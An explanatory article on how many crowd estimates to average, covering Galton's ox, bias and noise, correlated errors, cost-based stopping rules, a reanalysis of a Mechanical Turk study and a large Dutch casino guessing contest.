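# How many lay estimates to average: crowd size, noise and bias when crowd workers supply numbers

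## Guessing the weight of an ox: what averaging removes and what it leaves

The average of many people's guesses at a quantity tends to be closer to the true value than a typical single guess, an effect called the wisdom of crowds. Someone who needs a number and can't measure it cheaply can instead ask a group of untrained people and average their answers. Online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have made this quick by supplying crowd workers, who do small tasks for a small payment each. The buyer still has to decide how many workers to ask, since each additional one costs as much as the last but improves the average by less.

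The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton obtained the cards and discarded 13 as defective or illegible, leaving 787. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true dressed weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 per cent. Individual guesses were typically much less accurate. A quarter were below 1,162 lb and another quarter above 1,236 lb, so about half were wrong by about 3 per cent or more.

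The middle guess is the median, the number with as many guesses above it as below. Galton preferred it on democratic grounds, since a majority of the entrants would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The mean is the sum of the guesses divided by the number of guesses. R. H. Hooker, who had read the article in *Nature*, wished Galton had also reported the mean, and calculated it from the printed table as roughly 1,196 lb. Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, replied that the full set of cards gave 1,197 lb.

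Galton's article gave both the ox's weight and the median guess wrong by a pound. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers in London and found that the organiser had reported a weight of 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 lb, which Galton miscopied as 1,198. The true median, the 394th of the 787 guesses, was 1,208 lb. Galton's handwritten draft had this figure and the correct error of 11 lb, but that error did not fit with a weight of 1,198 lb, and in correcting the arithmetic he seems to have changed the median instead of the weight. On the corrected data, the median was 11 lb too high and the mean was right to the pound. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, still repeat the old figures.

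It is unclear whether this was a lay crowd. F. H. Perry-Coste, writing to *Nature* from Cornwall, suspected that the great majority of entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged the meat on living animals as part of their trade. Perry-Coste knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who ranked among the best judges in the district. Many entrants also competed often, compared notes afterwards and corrected their next guess. Galton replied that he had inferred that many were not experts, because there were so many entrants, the highest and lowest guesses were so far off, and people who know little about horses still bet on races. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include a line for the entrant's occupation.

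Nobody can settle the dispute now. The lowest twentieth of the guesses were more than 120 lb short, which suggests that some of the judges were poor. Still, Perry-Coste's point is a reason not to assume that the ox result carries over to paid crowd work. A butcher who guesses too high finds out at the scales, so a group of people with such practice will have lost much of any error they once shared. Crowd workers estimating an unfamiliar quantity have usually had no such practice.

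### Bias and noise

Galton's spread of guesses is enough to work out what a smaller crowd would have achieved. Write T for the true value and suppose that each person's estimate is T + b + e. The term b is the shared bias, the same for everybody. The term e is that person's own deviation, which is zero on average over the population and has a standard deviation of σ (the square root of the average squared deviation, the usual measure of spread). Now take the mean of n estimates from people whose deviations have nothing to do with one another. T and b come through untouched, since every estimate contains them. The deviations partly cancel. Variances of unrelated quantities add, so the sum of n deviations has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared difference between an estimate and the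 truth, and for the mean of n people it is

MSE = b² + σ²/n.

A larger crowd shrinks the second term, the noise, and does nothing to the first.

Galton measured the spread of the ox guesses by what statisticians then called the probable error, half the distance between the quartiles, which was 37 lb. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation, σ, of 54.9 lb. Pearson later computed σ directly in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* and got 61.9 lb. Wallis explains that the figures differ because the guesses had a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal curve, and the quartiles don't reflect how far the tails extend. Pearson's figure is the right one here because the noise in a mean depends on the tails too.

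If Galton had drawn a single card, the typical noise would have been the full 61.9 lb. It falls to 19.6 lb with 10 cards, 6.2 lb with 100, and 2.2 lb with all 787, if we treat those entrants as a sample of the larger public who might have entered. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of people, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

The mean's perfect score was partly luck. With noise of 2.2 lb, even a crowd with no shared bias would have hit the weight to the nearest pound only about 18 times in 100. The result is also consistent with a shared bias of up to about 4 lb in either direction, though that is still very small, a third of a per cent of the weight. Crowds have been less accurate on other quantities. Many similar tests have followed the one in *Nature*, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) gives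 the results of three, each with the mean as the crowd estimate (the single number computed from everybody's answers). The crowd was 1.8 per cent off for the length of a strip of paper, 16.5 per cent off for the candies in a jar and 28.4 per cent off for the pages in a book.

An invented example shows how the smaller of the two terms can become the larger. Suppose σ is 30 and the shared bias is 5, in the question's units.

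| People asked | Noise left (σ/√n) | Root of the MSE | Share of the MSE due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 22% |
| 30 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 97% |

Adding the first nine people to a single guesser reduces the typical error by almost 20 units, while adding the last 900 reduces it by only 0.7. For this question and these people, the typical error never falls below 5, however large the crowd.

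A biased crowd can still be useful, because the squared error of its mean never exceeds the average squared error of its members. Averaging several people's estimates is therefore at least as accurate, in expected squared error, as picking one of those people at random. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) uses this comparison to define a wise crowd and extends it to unequal weights, unequal biases and errors that depend on one another. The paper also reanalyses a sports betting experiment in which the information given to participants had increased individual bias. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than its members in every condition. This result is reassuring only if the alternative was to ask one member of the same crowd. An average that is 28 per cent off does not help someone who needs a number within 2 per cent of the truth,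 even if the individual guesses were worse.

### When errors move together

The formula above assumes that one person's deviation doesn't help predict another's, but often it does. People who learned the same rough facts, or who look at the same photograph taken from a misleading angle, tend to miss in the same direction on a given question, even if their errors cancel out over many questions.

Let ρ be the error correlation, the degree to which two people's errors move together from question to question: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The sum of n deviations now contains n variances of σ² and also n(n−1) covariances of ρσ² each. Divide by n² and the variance of the mean is

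σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

The part with ρ alone does not shrink. To see what such a crowd is worth, ask how many people with unrelated errors would leave the same variance. The answer is the effective crowd size,

n/(1 + (n−1)ρ),

and as n grows it approaches 1/ρ without ever passing it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence for normally distributed errors and found the limits on precision remarkably tight.

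Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the benefit of adding people. At ρ = 0.1, ten people are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand 9.9. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the inverse of this formula for human ratings of this kind, showing that it takes n₀(1−ρ)/(1−n₀ρ) people to match n₀ independent ones. At ρ = 0.05, matching 10 independent people takes 19, matching 15 takes 57, matching 19 takes 361, and no crowd can match 20.

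If the earlier example with σ = 30 and a bias of 5 also has a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors, the root of the MSE for 100 people, over many such questions, rises from 5.8 to 11.1. The floor rises from 5 to 10.7, which is the error for ten independent people in the table.

On a single question, a shared error looks like bias. Each person's deviation is the sum of a part that everybody shares on that question and a part of their own. In the example, the shared part has a standard deviation of 9.5. Suppose it happens to be +12 this time. Then every estimate is 12 too high on top of the standing bias, and the spread of the answers doesn't reveal this, because spread comes only from the parts that differ. Arbuzov (2026) likewise notes in *Decision System Engineering* that noise shared by a whole panel of judges would act just like a shared bias. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, twelve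 evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while the noise that is fresh in each judgment falls to 0.29 of one person's.

Telling the two apart requires a series of questions with known answers. If the crowd is 12 too high on one question, 7 too low on the next and 3 too high on the one after, the shared error varies by question and appears as correlation between any two respondents' errors. If the crowd is about 5 too high every time, the shared error is a standing bias, which a buyer could subtract. Galton had only one ox, so his 787 cards allow a fairly accurate estimate of σ but no estimate of ρ. The 2.2 lb of noise calculated from them does not include any error the whole crowd shared that day.

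Measured correlations can be very high, at least among experts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, all from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average, which by the formula makes the thirteen worth 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and they conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. The 1.6 should be treated with caution, because the cap of 1/ρ applies to correlated errors, and the *Time* figure is the correlation between the forecasts themselves, which can be a poor substitute. Two forecasters who were always right, for example, would correlate perfectly but have no error to share.

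If people's errors tend to be opposite, ρ is negative and, by the same formula, their average is more accurate than that of the same number of independent people. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that the ideal crowd's judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so a less skilled person who errs differently can be a better addition than a more skilled one who errs like the rest. A buyer of crowd work has few ways to arrange this, but it is at least a reason not to recruit everybody from one narrow group.

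The limit of 1/ρ holds for averages but not always for votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the same effective number for yes-or-no answers, then shows that under one simple pattern of copying, a majority verdict keeps becoming more sensitive to the evidence as the group grows, well after the effective number has leveled off.

### Three meanings of "enough"

A study on Mechanical Turk later settled on 10 or 11 workers, but such a figure is hard to judge without knowing what the workers were meant to be enough for. A buyer might mean at least three things by "enough", and they lead to quite different numbers for the same crowd.

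One is a target precision. The buyer wants the crowd estimate to fall within some tolerance of where an unlimited crowd would put it, 95 times in 100. A normal curve has 95 per cent of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, and the mean of a reasonably large crowd follows such a curve closely even when single guesses do not. Setting 1.96σ/√n equal to the tolerance gives

n = (1.96σ/tolerance)².

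For the ox, a tolerance of 10 lb requires 148 people and a tolerance of 5 lb requires 589. For the invented question with σ = 30, a tolerance of 10 requires 35 people and a tolerance of 1 requires 3,458. The rule's weakness is that it ignores shared bias. If the crowd has a shared bias of 5, the average of those 3,458 estimates will almost surely be within 1 unit of the crowd's underlying mean opinion, which is 5 units from the truth.

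A buyer who takes the bias seriously can stop when the noise is small beside it. If the noise term is to be no more than 1/k of the squared bias, then

n = kσ²/b².

With σ = 30 and b = 5, it takes 36 people to make the noise in the average equal to the bias (k = 1), and the root of the MSE is then 7.1, 41 per cent above the floor of 5. At k = 4 it takes 144 people to come within 12 per cent of the floor, and at k = 10 it takes 360 to come within 5 per cent. A larger bias calls for fewer people: if b is 15, k = 4 takes only 16, because most of the remaining error is bias, which averaging more estimates cannot remove. For a crowd like Galton's, with no detectable bias, the rule gives no stopping point. The rule also requires an estimate of b, which has to come from similar questions whose answers the buyer already knows.

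Neither rule mentions money. To bring it in, let c be the price of one more respondent and λ what the buyer would pay to lower the MSE by one squared unit. Adding the price of a sample to the harm done by its error is an old device in survey statistics: Aggarwal (1959), in *Bayes and Minimax Procedures in Sampling From Finite and Infinite Populations*, took the loss as the sum of one part proportional to the squared error and another proportional to the cost of the sample. Here the total to minimise is

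λ(b² + σ²/n) + cn.

An extra person changes it at the rate of c − λσ²/n². Set that to zero and

n = σ√(λ/c).

The formula for the cheapest crowd size doesn't include bias, because bias adds λb² to the total cost at every size. Suppose σ is 30, each squared unit of error costs the buyer $1 and each respondent costs 25 cents. The formula then gives 60 people. The table shows the total loss for half and double that number, at three levels of bias.

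| People asked | Loss with no bias | Loss with a bias of 5 | Loss with a bias of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $37.50 | $62.50 | $2,537.50 |
| 60 | $30.00 | $55.00 | $2,530.00 |
| 120 | $37.50 | $62.50 | $2,537.50 |

Sixty people give the lowest total cost in every column. At that size the buyer spends $15 on people and loses $15 to noise, and the two amounts are always equal at the best n. Using 45 or 80 people would cost only $1.25 more, so a rough guess at σ is enough, and that is usually all the buyer has before the answers come in. Even if each respondent cost a quarter as much, the best n would only double.

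Correlated errors barely change the best crowd size. The part of the variance that averaging can't shrink, ρσ², drops out of the calculation just as the bias did, and the best n becomes σ√((1−ρ)λ/c). With ρ = 0.1, that is 57 people instead of 60. At this correlation, either crowd has an effective size below 10, but 57 people are still worth paying for because effective size compares total variances, and averaging still reduces the part of the error that is each person's own.

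The cost formula does not show whether to ask a crowd at all. With a bias of 50, even the best crowd size leaves a loss of $2,530, and spending money on a better question or better-informed people would almost always help more than adding respondents.

For the crowd with σ = 30 and a bias of 5, a tolerance of 10 requires 35 people, reducing the noise variance to a quarter of the squared bias requires 144, and the prices above give 60. If the bias triples, the second figure drops to 16 and the other two don't change. People who agree entirely about the crowd may therefore still disagree about how many guesses are enough, because they use different criteria.

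### Mean or median

These numbers are all for the mean. If errors have a bell-shaped distribution, the median of a large crowd has a variance of about 1.57σ²/n (the factor is π/2), so it takes 57 per cent more people to reach the same precision. Getting within 10 lb of the ox's weight would take 232 people with the median, compared with 148 with the mean. Roughly speaking, the median uses the order of the guesses but ignores the distances between them, which carry information when errors are bell-shaped.

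The guesses Galton collected did not quite follow a bell curve. The lower quartile lay 45 lb below his published median and the upper quartile only 29 lb above it, so low guesses strayed further than high ones. The noise in a median depends on how densely the guesses cluster around it, and in Galton's table the middle fifth lay between 1,188 and 1,219 lb. This implies noise of about 2.8 lb for the median of 787 people, against 2.2 lb for the mean, which is close to the ratio for a bell curve. But the median was 11 lb too high, an error four times its noise, which chance can hardly explain. With more people of the same sort, the median would still have been about 11 lb too high and the mean still about right. Shared bias therefore depends on the rule for combining the guesses as well as on the people who make them.

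In this case the long tail of low guesses pulled the mean down from the median to the true weight, but there is no reason to expect a tail to correct the mean in general. Where guesses have a long tail on the high side, a common alternative is the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms and converts the result back. The median also has an advantage that the 57 per cent figure doesn't measure. Galton recommended it to juries setting damages because removing any one value can shift it by only half a place in the order, while a small group's mean may move a long way. Dietrich and List imagine a few entrants at Plymouth guessing zero or a million pounds. Adding one guess of a million pounds to the 787 cards would have raised the mean from 1,197 lb to about 2,465 lb, but moved the median by a pound or so at most.

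## The Mechanical Turk study that answered 10 or 11 workers

Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2016), in *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?*, ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find the best crowd size. The studies used different tasks and different ways of paying, yet they arrived at 11 workers in the first two and 10 in the third, an agreement they found surprising. The agreement comes from their method, which would have given 10 or 11 for almost any workers doing almost any task, so it doesn't show that a buyer could use the same number for almost any job.

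### Three texts and four basketball games

In the first study, 50 workers living in the United States each read three short texts. One was four lines of a love sonnet by Pablo Neruda and another was four lines of a children's poem about a cow, both with errors the researchers had added. The third was random words. Workers scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on its grammar, on its clarity and on whether it could belong to a love poem. The researchers treated the median score of five professors and tutors of English at the University of Waterloo as correct. Each worker received 20 cents.

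The second study gave the same texts to 50 new workers and offered a bonus of up to 10 cents, which grew with the number of other workers who had given the same answers. A worker who expected others to see the texts the same way could therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

In the third study, 40 workers estimated the probability that the home team would win each of four professional basketball games, two involving the Chicago Bulls and two involving the Los Angeles Lakers. They earned 10 cents plus up to 10 cents per game, under a scoring rule that pays best on average when people report what they believe. The correct answer was 1 if the home team won and 0 if it lost.

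To see how accuracy changed with crowd size, Carvalho and colleagues drew random samples from the workers in each study. For a crowd of five, they drew five workers' answers, putting each back before drawing the next, and averaged them. They then calculated the squared difference from the correct answer, averaged over the three criteria or the two games. They repeated this 100,000 times for every crowd size from 1 to 50, or to 40 in the basketball study. For the sonnet in the first study, the average error fell from 0.71 with one worker to 0.29 with 50. In every case, the error fell steeply at first, then levelled off well above zero.

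The researchers then had to decide where each curve became flat. In an earlier paper, they had stopped when one more worker reduced the error by less than 2 per cent, but that threshold was hard to justify over any other. This time they approximated each curve with straight lines, using an algorithm that chose the breaks between lines to minimise the total squared gap between the lines and the curve. Three lines fitted best. The breaks came at 3 and 11 workers for all six text curves, and the researchers reported breaks at 2 and 10 for both basketball curves. They took the last break as the optimal number of workers because the error hardly changes after it.

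### Why every task gave nearly the same number

The paper does not contain the argument that follows, but it needs only the earlier formula that splits the mean squared error into bias and noise. Because each answer goes back into the pool before the next draw, the draws are independent, and the expected error of a crowd of n is exactly

F + V/n.

V is the variance of the answers in the pool, and F is the squared error of the pool's own average.

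Every curve in the three studies therefore has the form V/n + F. Adding F raises the curve and its best-fitting lines by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. Multiplying by V multiplies every squared gap by V², wherever the breaks are, so the same placement of breaks still gives the smallest total. The breaks depend only on the range of crowd sizes tested and the settings of the fit, such as the number of lines and the shortest line allowed, so fifty workers scoring at random would have produced the same breaks.

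Fitting three lines to 1/n itself can find the breaks without any data. The results below are for fits in which each line must cover at least three crowd sizes.

| Largest crowd size tested | Last break |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7 |
| 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 14 |

Carvalho and colleagues published the figures for 40 and 50. With 100 workers per study, they would have recommended 14. The settings matter as much as the number of workers. With crowd sizes up to 50, adding a fourth line moves the last break to 17, and allowing lines that cover only two crowd sizes moves it to 9.

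The published errors provide another check. For each task, the error is F + V for one worker and F + V/50 (or V/40) for the largest crowd, so we can solve for both V and F.

| Task | Error, one worker | Error, largest crowd | V | F | Last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, sonnet | 0.71 | 0.290 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 11 |
| Study 1, cow poem | 0.57 | 0.188 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 11 |
| Study 1, random words | 0.73 | 0.376 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 11 |
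| Study 2, sonnet | 0.63 | 0.270 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 11 |
| Study 2, cow poem | 0.51 | 0.143 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 11 |
| Study 2, random words | 0.55 | 0.211 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Study 3, Bulls games | 0.40 | 0.269 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 10 |
| Study 3, Lakers games | 0.37 | 0.281 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 10 |

V and F also determine the predicted slopes of the three lines. For the sonnet in the first study, these are −0.143, −0.0092 and −0.0006. The paper reports slopes in that study steeper than −0.11 for the first line, between −0.009 and −0.007 for the second and about −0.0005 for the third. The other tasks agree about as well, with one exception in the basketball study. The paper puts the first break there at 2, which would give the first lines slopes of −0.067 and −0.046, but the published slopes are −0.044 and −0.029. A break at 3 would give −0.045 and −0.031, so the reported 2 is probably an error.

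The noise, V, was nearly five times as large for the sonnet in the first study as for the Lakers games, yet the last break moved only from 11 to 10, and that was because the range of crowd sizes was shorter. The approach could not have detected a difference, so the agreement does not show that it was robust to the task and the pay, as Carvalho and colleagues concluded. The 2 per cent rule they abandoned would at least have given an answer that depended on the workers. If it means 2 per cent of the current error, it stops at 4 workers for the Lakers games and at about 10 for the cow poem in the second study.

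The resampling also makes the effect of the bonus look more certain than it is. Errors in the second study were lower for all three texts, and Carvalho and colleagues reported a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for the differences. But that test compared resamples, and a researcher can draw any number of those from the same hundred people. If we compare the workers instead, the biggest gap in average individual error (0.73 against 0.55, for the random words) is only about 1.2 standard errors. The bonus may have helped, but a gap that size could easily be chance.

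### What eleven workers leave

Averaging the estimates of 11 workers reduces the noise from V to V/11, which is about 91 per cent of the reduction that averaging can achieve. This holds for any study of this kind, whoever the workers are, and it explains why 11 often looks like enough on a graph.

Whether the last 9 per cent matters depends on how large V is and what the buyer has at stake. For the cow poem in the second study, the error with 11 workers was still 25 per cent above F. For the Lakers games, it was only 3 per cent above with 10 workers, because there was little noise to remove.

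Carvalho and colleagues say that costs are easy to include, and that the buyer should hire as many workers as the budget allows, up to the optimal number. Under this rule, the optimal number doesn't depend on the price of a worker or the value of a better answer. The cost formula in the previous section, n = σ√(λ/c), uses both. In the first study, each worker cost 20 cents, and V, which replaces σ² in the formula, averaged 0.39 over the three texts. With these values, the best crowd size depends on what the buyer would pay to lower the average error by 0.01.

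| Value of lowering the error by 0.01 | Best crowd size |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | 4 |
| $1 | 14 |
| $10 | 44 |

In the last case, stopping at 11 workers saves $6.60 in pay but gives up almost $27 worth of accuracy. In the first, hiring 11 wastes money even if the budget allows it. A buyer who knows which workers are good can also spend the budget on a few of the best instead of on as many as it will cover. *Cheaper and Better* (Li and Liu, 2015) studied this option for labelling tasks.

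F includes more than the workers' shared bias. It is the squared error of the average of the 50 people who happened to take part, so it also includes the noise of a crowd of 50, about 0.01 for the sonnet. F also depends on what counts as correct. The answer choices used deliberately subjective wording, such as "a few" or "a lot" of grammar mistakes, and the five experts did not always agree. On the cow poem, the experts' scores had an average squared difference of 0.20 from their median. F for the workers was 0.18 in the first study and 0.14 in the second, so the crowd's average was closer to the official answer than a typical expert was, even though the official answer came from those experts.

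In the basketball study, F also includes the luck of the games. Someone who knew that a team had exactly a 70 per cent chance of winning would still have an expected squared error of 0.21, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Answering 50 per cent every time guarantees an error of 0.25, and the crowds of 40 did worse than that on both tasks, with errors of 0.27 and 0.28. But each task had only two games, which is too few to tell whether the crowds were biased or unlucky. A crowd that gave 60 per cent to the eventual winner in one game and 60 per cent to the eventual loser in the other would have an average error of 0.26.

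### Older rules of thumb

Forecasting researchers had recommended small groups for decades, mostly of experts. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) advises averaging at least five forecasts when they are inexpensive, preferably ones based on different methods and different data. In 30 comparisons that Armstrong collected, an equally weighted average had 12.5 per cent less error than the typical single forecast, with reductions ranging from 3 to 24 per cent.

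The studies behind this advice roughly follow the same 1/n curve. In one of them, Batchelor and Dua used forecasts from 22 economists. Averaging two forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 9.2 per cent on average, and averaging ten reduced it by 16.4 per cent. If the removable part of the error shrinks as 1/n, averaging two forecasts removes half of it and averaging ten removes nine-tenths. A 9.2 per cent reduction for two therefore implies 16.6 per cent for ten, and only 18.4 per cent for an unlimited number of such economists.

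Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, tested every possible combination of the thirteen *Time* magazine forecasters from the previous section. A single forecaster was wrong by 10.52 per cent on average, two by 8.89 per cent, five by 7.69 per cent and all thirteen by 7.19 per cent. Going from one forecaster to five therefore achieved 85 per cent of the total reduction in error, compared with the 87 per cent that a pure 1/n curve would give. The worst individual was off by 20 per cent and the worst group of five by less than 13 per cent, so larger groups also limited the error from an unlucky choice of forecasters.

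Averaging five estimates removes 80 per cent of the removable noise, whether they come from economists or crowd workers. Five experts are often enough because they share so much of their error that there is little noise to remove. Lay guesses can contain much more noise. In the invented example from the previous section, with a spread of 30 and a bias of 5, averaging five guesses would leave a noise variance of 180 and a squared bias of 25. A buyer who stopped at Armstrong's minimum would still have an error that was mostly noise.

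The psychologist Robin Hogarth reached a similar range in 1978 from theory. As Armstrong reports it, the advice was to consult at least six experts but no more than 20. Hogarth measured success by correlation: how closely the group's average rises and falls with the truth from one case to the next. Broomell and Budescu give the formula. If v is the average correlation of one expert's judgments with the truth and r is the average correlation between two experts' judgments, the correlation of the group's average with the truth is

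v√n / √(1 + (n−1)r).

It rises with n towards a ceiling of v/√r. With r at 0.3, six experts reach 85 per cent of that ceiling and 20 reach 95 per cent. With r at 0.6, as among the *Time* forecasters, six reach 95 per cent. So the range makes sense for experts who agree fairly well, but it relies on correlation, which can't detect a constant bias. If every expert's estimates were 50 units too high, all these correlations would be the same. This is a problem for anyone who needs the number itself rather than a ranking of cases.

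*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provided an early benchmark for crowd workers. Six experts had rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive they were overall. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk rated each headline, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2. Snow and colleagues then measured how many workers' ratings they had to average to correlate with the other experts' ratings at least as well as a single expert's did.

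| Rating | Correlation, one expert | Correlation, ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Overall positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

Over all seven ratings together, four workers were enough to match one expert. People tend to remember that figure, but the number for individual ratings ranged from two to more than ten. It depends on the experts as well as the workers: two workers were enough for anger partly because the experts agreed so little about it that one expert was easy to match. Like Hogarth's rule, the test does not account for any tendency of the workers to rate everything too high or too low.

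Hogarth's formula fits these results closely, although neither paper makes the comparison. For each rating, the published correlations for one worker and for ten give r, and the formula then predicts the correlation for the number of workers in the last column. For anger, it predicts 0.537 with two workers, and Snow and colleagues measured 0.536. The predictions for disgust, sadness, joy and surprise are also within about 0.002, while the prediction for the overall rating is 0.02 too low. For fear, the formula suggests that about 15 workers would have matched an expert, so the experiment may have used too few workers.

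Nobody seems to have repeated this test with today's crowd workers, but later research has shown where such rules stop applying. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) describes work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues on choices such as which candidate will win an election or which diagnosis fits a patient. For these choices, groups of around five to seven are likely to do better than larger ones. This doesn't hold for averaged numbers, because their expected squared error keeps falling as n grows.

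*RoPoLL* (2026) studies panels of language models that score text, and finds that the gains from adding judges level off at about three. It attributes this to the correlation between the judges' scores, which averaged 0.49 on two of its datasets and 0.71 on a third. But in a plain average of equally good judges, three remove two-thirds of the noise that averaging can remove, whatever the correlation. A higher correlation leaves less of this noise to remove, so the curve looks flatter beyond three judges.

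*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that having more experts on a panel improved statistical accuracy (how well the stated probabilities fit what happened) but made the average percentage error worse. The percentage errors had very fat tails because a few answers were wildly wrong, and a larger panel is more likely to include one of those. When a single answer can outweigh all the others, a plain average may need far more than 11 people to stabilize.

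## More than a million guesses in a casino contest

Few crowds have been large enough to show the error that remains once averaging has removed nearly all the noise. One such crowd entered a guessing contest that Holland Casino, a state-owned chain in the Netherlands, ran in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Every visitor received a code to enter the contest. A transparent container shaped like a champagne glass stood just inside the entrance of each casino. It held imitation pearls in the first year, pearls and diamonds in the second and casino chips in the third. The closest guess at the number of objects won €100,000.

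*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports that the contests drew 1,165,234 estimates from about 160,000 players a year.

| Year | Estimates | True number | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 369,260 | 12,564 | 74,936 (496% too high) | 10,168 (19% too low) |
| 2014 | 388,352 | 23,363 | 104,209 (346% too high) | 15,986 (32% too low) |
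| 2015 | 407,622 | 22,186 | 224,278 (911% too high) | 41,278 (86% too high) |

The arithmetic mean was right to the pound for Galton's ox, but in these contests it was closer to the truth than only 10 to 14 per cent of individual guesses. The geometric mean was closer than 90 per cent of them in 2013, 84 per cent in 2014 and about half in 2015. Sixteen players named the exact number in 2013, and one did so in each later year. That took no special skill, because with so many guesses spread so widely, chance alone would produce about seven exact hits in the first contest and four in each of the others.

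### Why a few guesses dominate the mean

Guesses at a large number, such as the number of pearls in a pile, can't go below zero but have no upper limit. People also seem to judge large numbers by their rough order of magnitude. *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, a 2020 paper on 32 estimation questions, gives this as the reason that guesses tend to have a long tail on the high side while their logarithms are much more symmetric. The way people work out an answer may add to the skew. A player who multiplies the width, depth and height of the pile, and overestimates each by 50%, gets an answer about 3.4 times the true number.

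Errors of this kind are ratios, so being too high and too low by the same factor doesn't cancel in an ordinary average. Suppose the true number is 20,000 and three people guess 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000. The low and high guesses are each off by a factor of ten, but the arithmetic mean is 74,000. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 20,000, because on a logarithmic scale the two wrong guesses are equally far below and above the true number.

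In the casino contests, the standard deviation of the guesses' natural logarithms, s, was about 1.75, so a typical guess was wrong by a factor of nearly six. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the guesses have a log-normal distribution. When s is 1.75, the highest 5 per cent of such guesses contribute 54 per cent of the total, and four guesses in five lie below the arithmetic mean.

A larger crowd doesn't help with this, because as the crowd grows, the arithmetic mean of log-normal guesses settles at exp(s²/2) times their median. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) uses this formula to show when the truth lies between the median and the mean. For the casino contest, the formula gives a factor of about 4.6. The arithmetic means were 5.4 to 7.4 times the geometric means, so the highest guesses were probably more extreme than a log-normal curve implies.

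The mean still does no worse than its members' average squared error, but only because a few enormous guesses make that average enormous too.

The arithmetic mean also needs more people than the geometric mean to become stable. For log-normal guesses, the squared relative noise is (exp(s²) − 1)/n for the arithmetic mean and about s²/n for the geometric mean. The table shows how many people each mean needs for its typical noise to fall to 10 per cent of the value it approaches as the crowd grows.

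| s | Typical guess wrong by a factor of | People needed, geometric mean | People needed, arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean settles above the median by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 25 | 28 | 13% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 100 | 172 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 225 | 849 | 208% |
| 1.75 | 5.8 | 306 | 2,038 | 362% |

When guesses vary as widely as they did in the casino contest, a buyer who uses the arithmetic mean has to pay almost seven times as many people, and the average converges on a value much further from the typical respondent's estimate.

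### Geometric mean or median

The choice of average matters much less when the guesses stay within a narrow range. Martynov (2020), in *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, collected 45 guesses of a person's height and weight for each photograph and found that the mean and median were almost equally accurate. The uncertainty in the average error became very small after about 30 guesses, but the estimates were still too inaccurate for practical use. In economic forecasting, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* found that the median beat the mean in only 50.4 per cent of contests. By contrast, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) analyses an experiment with heavily skewed answers. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in 21.3 per cent of cases, and the geometric mean was closer in 77.1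 per cent.

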